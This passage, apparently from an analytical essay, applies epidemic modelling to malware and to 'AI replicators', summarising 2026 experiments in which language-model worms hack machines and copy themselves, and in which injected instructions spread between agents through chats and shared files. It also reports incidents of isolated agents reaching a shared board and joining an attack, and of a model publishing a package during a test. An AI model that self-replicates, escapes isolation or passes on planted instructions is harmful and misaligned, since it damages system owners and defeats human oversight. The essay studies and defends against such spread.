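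A ranking can also come from the model's formula rather than from evidence. Ghosh and Kumar calculate that a 1 per cent rise in the transmission rate raises their threshold quantity by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in the treatment rate lowers it by almost as much. The threshold quantity is the square root of an expression proportional to the transmission rate, so the 0.5 would be the same for any worm. The treatment figure is also close to 0.5 whenever devices are treated much faster than they wear out.

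Another reason for caution comes from *Initial growth rates of malware epidemics fail to predict their reach* (Muchnik, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2020), which studied 139,962 malware strains recorded by Microsoft's Defender anti-virus program in 2017 and 2018. The 0.6 per cent of machines infected most often accounted for 10 per cent of all infections. Most strains reached these machines early and declined once few of them were left uninfected. Among strains that reached up to a few thousand machines, those that grew faster at first tended to reach fewer machines in the end.

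The strains also spread by email and websites, so some of the early growth probably reflects how hard the attackers pushed them. This makes the data a weaker test of epidemic models than the size of the dataset suggests. But Muchnik and colleagues also found a better predictor of a strain's reach than its growth. The strains with the largest reach infected relatively few of the frequently infected machines from the start. The researchers therefore advise defenders to look at which machines are infected instead of at the effect on R0 or on a matrix of classes.

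A model with two classes can explain why this works. Suppose a machine infected with strain A causes, on average, 1.0 infections among frequently infected machines and 0.5 among the others, while one infected with strain B causes 0.1 and 1.4. Both strains have an R0 of 1.5 and grow equally fast at first. Protecting the frequently infected machines reduces R0 to 0.5 for strain A, but only to 1.4 for strain B. Two thirds of strain A's early infections are in frequently infected machines, compared with one in 15 of strain B's, so the early mix is enough to choose the right measure. That depends on the assumption that every infected machine causes the same infections, whatever its class. Engineering computers, cloud accounts and software packages don't meet this assumption.

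## What AI replicators share with these worms, and where they differ

An AI replicator is an AI system that installs working copies of itself, or of the instructions that drive it, on further hosts. In some 2026 experiments, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) copied its whole model file to other machines, along with the software that lets it act on a computer. In others, only text spread. An AI agent (a language model with permission to read files, send messages and run programs) followed instructions it had read and passed them to other agents. A copied model needs a powerful machine to run on, but copied text doesn't because every agent that reads it already has a model.

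### Four classes of host

Model hosts are machines that can run the model. In the experiments below, this took at least one graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory, which ordinary office computers lack. Footholds are machines too weak to run the model. They run only the software around it and send requests to a model elsewhere. The replicator uses accounts to pay for rented computers or for access to a company's model. Agents belong to other people and read text the replicator has written.

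| Host class | How it passes the replicator on | When it is a dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Model hosts | Attack other machines and answer footholds' questions | They can reach no other vulnerable machine |
| Footholds | Attack other machines | No model answers them |
| Accounts | Pay for new model hosts, or give footholds access to a model | The replicator collects the key but never uses it, or somebody revokes it |
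| Agents | Write text that other agents read | They leave the instructions out, or no agent reads what they write |

With four classes, K has 16 entries, many of which are zero for any one replicator. For example, if only text spreads, the only nonzero entry is the one for agents infecting agents, unless the text also makes an agent install something on a machine.

Footholds can turn into dead ends during an outbreak. In this invented example, 15 per cent of vulnerable machines can run the model, a model host infects two machines before it is cleaned, and a foothold infects one:

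| | One infected model host | One infected foothold |
|---|---|---|
| New infections in model hosts | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| New infections in footholds | 1.7 | 0.85 |

As with Mirai's random scanning, R0 is the sum of the diagonal entries, 1.15. If defenders cut the footholds off from every model, the footholds' column drops to zero and R0 falls to 0.3. Mirai's infected devices depended on the loader in the same way. But a replicator's footholds can switch to any infected model host they can reach, so defenders would have to block all of those hosts.

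### Copying a model from machine to machine

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm around a freely downloadable model from 2025 and released it in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. These imitated Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small connected devices, and five of them stood for machines with GPUs. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, and did not intervene after the start. In an average run, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. Its chains of copies reached 5.1 generations on average and seven at most. (The paper also says that the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network. That is 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses it identified; as a share of 33 machines it is 70 per cent.)

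Single attempts were less reliable. The worm identified the right weakness in 82 per cent of attempts, but only 44 per cent of its attempts to take control succeeded, mostly because of errors in the code it wrote. Once it had control, it copied itself 88 per cent of the time. Repetition made up for many failures: three independent attempts with a 44 per cent chance each would succeed at least once 82 per cent of the time. The real attempts can't have been independent, though, because the worm still didn't control about ten machines per run after a week.

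The main runs did not test whether the worm could run on stolen computing power alone. The researchers had too few GPUs to equip every test network, so all 15 runs shared a pool of 30 GPUs outside the networks. In a separate test, they gave the worm administrator access to GPU machines and asked it to set up a copy with its own running model. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (69 per cent), compared with 30 of 32 for ordinary copies.

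The shared pool may also explain why infections grew linearly at first, by about three machines a day. It could handle only about ten queries at a time for each run, which limited the number of attacks no matter how many machines were infected.

Nobody cleaned the infected machines, so the experiment has no removal rate and no R0. The worm's rate of spread gives only a rough idea of how quickly defenders would need to clean machines. If the first infected machine caused three infections a day, defenders would have to clean machines within about eight hours on average to keep R0 below 1. But each infected machine caused an average of only about one infection every three days over the five days the worm took to reach half the network, and at that rate cleaning within three days would have been enough.

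Guan and colleagues published infection trees that name each machine and a list of each machine's type, so anyone could count the infections within and between classes, which Stuxnet's logs did not allow. However, the counts would describe GPU machines that borrowed their model from the pool, and a network in which every machine was vulnerable, could reach every other and had no defensive software.

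A month earlier, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research had tested whether a model could carry out every step of copying a model to another machine, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave the model one target machine at a time, each with a single easy weakness and no defences. A run succeeded if the model broke in, copied a model file across and set up a copy that answered questions.

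| Model | Model it copied | Runs without a refusal | Runs with a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 25 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 33% |

These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B, which needed two GPUs, refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it copied itself in 7 per cent of all its runs.

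Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, but it was installing Qwen rather than copying itself. The researchers had both Claude and GPT install Qwen because only the companies that run those two models have their files. In the epidemic model, an infection that Claude starts this way is a seed, because the new copy is Qwen and any further spread happens at Qwen's rate.

The researchers also started new attacks from successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B. The success rate was 19 per cent for the first hop, 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third. At these rates, a new chain with one attempt per hop would complete all three hops about once in 1,000 tries. The decline doesn't prove that copies were weaker than the original, because the targets at each hop had different vulnerabilities.

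R0 can exceed 1 even when the success rate per target is low, because a copy can attack many targets before it is removed. R0 reaches about 1 when each copy attacks three targets at a 33 per cent success rate, or 17 at 6 per cent.

In another run, Qwen3.6-27B completed three hops without help in 2 hours and 41 minutes, from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Every machine had a large enough GPU, and the researchers had set each one to point to the next. The run shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed or how long a replicator would need to find targets by itself.

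### An R0 that rests on an assumed removal rate

Text can spread between agents without any of this copying. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents with more than 40,000 active installations. Their worm is a set of instructions that an agent stores in its own settings and passes to other agents in shared chats. In 2,250 trials with five models, the agent stored the instructions, carried them out and passed them on 63 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent for Minimax-M2.5.

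A Mirai infection ends when somebody restarts the device. Here, all 90 infected agents that the researchers restarted five times still held the instructions afterwards. Somebody has to remove them, and the researchers had no data on how often people do. They assumed that each infected agent meets five others per "interaction cycle" and that people clean 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle. With k contacts, a success rate of s and a share c cleaned per cycle, their formula is

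R0 = ln(1 + ks) / −ln(1 − c).

The logarithms turn growth and cleaning per cycle into continuous rates. Across the five models, ks runs from 2.0 to 4.2, and R0 from 21 to 32. If people clean 50 per cent of infected agents per cycle, the same formula gives 1.6 to 2.4. The number of contacts matters as well. This table keeps the success rate at the measured 63 per cent and changes only the two assumptions:

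| Contacts per cycle | 5% cleaned per cycle | 20% cleaned per cycle | 50% cleaned per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 15.9 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 27.7 | 6.4 | 2.1 |

The same experimental result is therefore compatible with an R0 of 28 and with an outbreak that dies out. Zhang and colleagues calculated that in the 50 per cent case between 37 and 58 per cent of agents would stay infected, compared with 95 to 97 per cent in the main case. They concluded that cleaning alone cannot prevent a large outbreak. Under the formula, with five contacts per cycle, people would have to clean 67 to 81 per cent of infected agents every cycle to reach the threshold, which is a demanding target. But the paper does not give the length of a cycle. Cleaning 5 per cent per cycle makes infections last about 20 cycles, which is less than a day if a cycle is an hour and more than four months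 if it is a week.

Readers could also mistake ks for R0, because the paper labels it "R0". It is only a transmission rate, the 2.0 to 4.2 infections that an agent causes per cycle.

The experiments on defences are more informative than the projection. When the researchers stopped agents from running unapproved commands, the worm could no longer do its damage, but agents stored and passed on the instructions almost as often as before, which makes them carriers, like USB drives. When the researchers isolated agents so that they could not permanently change their own settings, infections fell to zero, which sets the agents' row in the model to zero. None of the 50 backed-up or active configurations they found on GitHub had this isolation switched on, although people who publish their settings may not be typical users.

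### Who infected whom

AgentWorm's projection gives every agent the same number of contacts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) traced actual transmissions and found them very uneven. In its simulations, each user had an agent with a private memory, and agents could affect one another only through files their users exchanged. The researchers planted instructions in three files in each of three 30-agent communities, and tested each community with four models. Of the 360 agents in these runs, 318 became infected.

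Of those 318, 53 per cent infected no one, while the most active 20 per cent caused 69 per cent of all transmissions. Late infection explains only part of this, since 43 per cent of the agents infected by step 30, with about 20 steps left, also infected no one. The three agents that infected the most others each had the most widely read files in their run, so screening a few people's files could prevent a large share of infections.

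Agents infected in the first 15 steps went on to infect an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model. A single agent can shift these averages a lot, because each comes from only 19 to 30 agents. The highest average, 2.1 for Kimi-K2.6, includes one agent that infected 19 others. The other 24 agents averaged about 1.4.

These numbers aren't estimates of R0 for a larger population either, because a community of 30 soon runs short of clean agents, which lowers them. Nobody cleared the agents' memories, so infections lasted until the simulation ended and, as with AgentWorm, the removal rate is missing.

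Cleaning agents might not be enough, because the shared files also carry the instructions. One file directly infected 14 agents over 41 steps. Including the infections those agents passed on, it accounted for 22 of the 30 infections in its run. If a user clears an agent's memory but the file stays in circulation, the agent can be reinfected the next time it reads the file. Files therefore need their own class in the matrix, as software packages did.

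The spread also depended on the attacker's server, which put a clean copy of the instructions into each new file. When the researchers tested a version without the server on another model, infected agents left the instructions out of 32 per cent of the files they wrote at the first hop and about 65 per cent at the second and third. Blocking the server would therefore weaken the outbreak considerably, but might not end it.

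### Would an AI replicator have a higher R0 than a worm?

An AI replicator may have a higher R0 than a conventional worm because it can find ways into machines that its makers never planned for. A conventional worm has a fixed set of routes, and a patch can close them, as it did for the German routers. Suppose half of all machines have one weakness and, independently, half have another. A worm that can use only the first weakness can infect 50 per cent of machines, and none once everybody has patched that weakness. A replicator that can use both can infect 75 per cent, and still 50 per cent after the same patch. Its R0 is 1.5 times as high before the patch, which cuts it by only a third.

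Guan and colleagues offer some evidence for this. Using published descriptions that the researchers had supplied, their worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with weaknesses that became public after the model's training. It also took control of very different kinds of machine in the same run. A few times, it rewrote its own code when an attempt failed. A replicator could therefore change K by itself in the middle of an outbreak, whereas Mirai gained new routes only when its operators released a new version.

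The case for a lower R0 rests mainly on the need for GPUs. If the computing power of infected model hosts limits how many attacks a replicator can make, additional footholds don't produce more infections, and the outbreak can sustain itself only if each model host leads to at least one other. In the test network, 5 of 33 machines counted as having GPUs. The worm would have to break into 6.6 machines, on average, to find one with a GPU, and into almost ten to get a working model, because installation succeeded only 69 per cent of the time. Mirai, by contrast, could use every device it infected to look for more.

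We don't know how scarce suitable machines are outside the laboratory. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped in four years, most of them large enough for their model, but we don't know how many are in machines that an attacker could reach. A replicator could avoid a shortage by using stolen accounts to rent GPUs or to use a company's model. None of the four studies tested this, so the row and column for accounts are empty. An account is one of the easier hosts to remove, because the company that issued it can close it.

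Slow attacks and copying errors also limit the replicator's spread. The worm in the test network needed hundreds of answers from its model for each target and took about five days to reach half of 33 machines, whereas Code-Red spread across the internet in less than a day. Slower attacks mean fewer infections before removal. Conventional worms copy themselves exactly, but a model that rewrites instructions in its own words can lose part of them. In AgentWorm's test, which was limited to five hops, chains that relied on rewriting lasted 3.0 hops on average, while chains that passed on an unchanged package lasted 4.8. The entries of K can therefore fall from one generation to the next, so an outbreak can start above the threshold and still fade.

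For replicators that copy a whole model, the case for a lower R0 currently seems stronger, at least where few machines have GPUs. That case will weaken if useful models come to run on ordinary computers. It hardly applies to text that spreads between agents, because the text needs no extra hardware. Whether its R0 is lower depends on the removal rate and the number of contacts, and nobody has measured either in real use.

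### Evidence from outside these experiments

Some agents resist hostile text well. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an OpenClaw agent to try to make it reveal a secret. None of about 6,000 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent and equally skilled, the chance of success per email was probably below one in 2,000. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with rules against revealing secrets, changing its own files or running commands because of an email. The rules alone probably don't explain the result, since in AgentWorm the strictest set of rules only reduced the success rate from 65 to 37 per cent. But Zhang and colleagues tested other models, and their worm could send several messages per attempt. If the models account for most of the difference, agents that run on different models belong in separate host classes.

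Self-copying text has also appeared without anyone designing it for an experiment on spread. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that while it was training its models to withstand attacks, instructions emerged that copy themselves into emails, files and chat messages. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation. The paper also cites a count of 506 posts within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents, that contained hidden instructions for AI readers. These were attempts, and we don't know whether any agent passed the instructions on.

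In a July 2026 incident, AI agents influenced one another on a large scale. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to use a shared message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it, and 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were already running and did not need to copy themselves to take part, so the 58 per cent who joined should not be read as the infected share of a population. We also can't tell from the total how many joined because of another agent's message and how many would have joined anyway. To separate the two, we would need to know what each agent had read before it joined.

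Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed another incident the same month. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), one of the company's models published a package on PyPI during a misconfigured test, and the package ran on 15 systems. The package did not copy itself, so in the matrix for package worms, the entry from packages to machines would be 15 and the return entry zero. As with any one-way bridge, R0 is therefore zero even though the package reached 15 systems.
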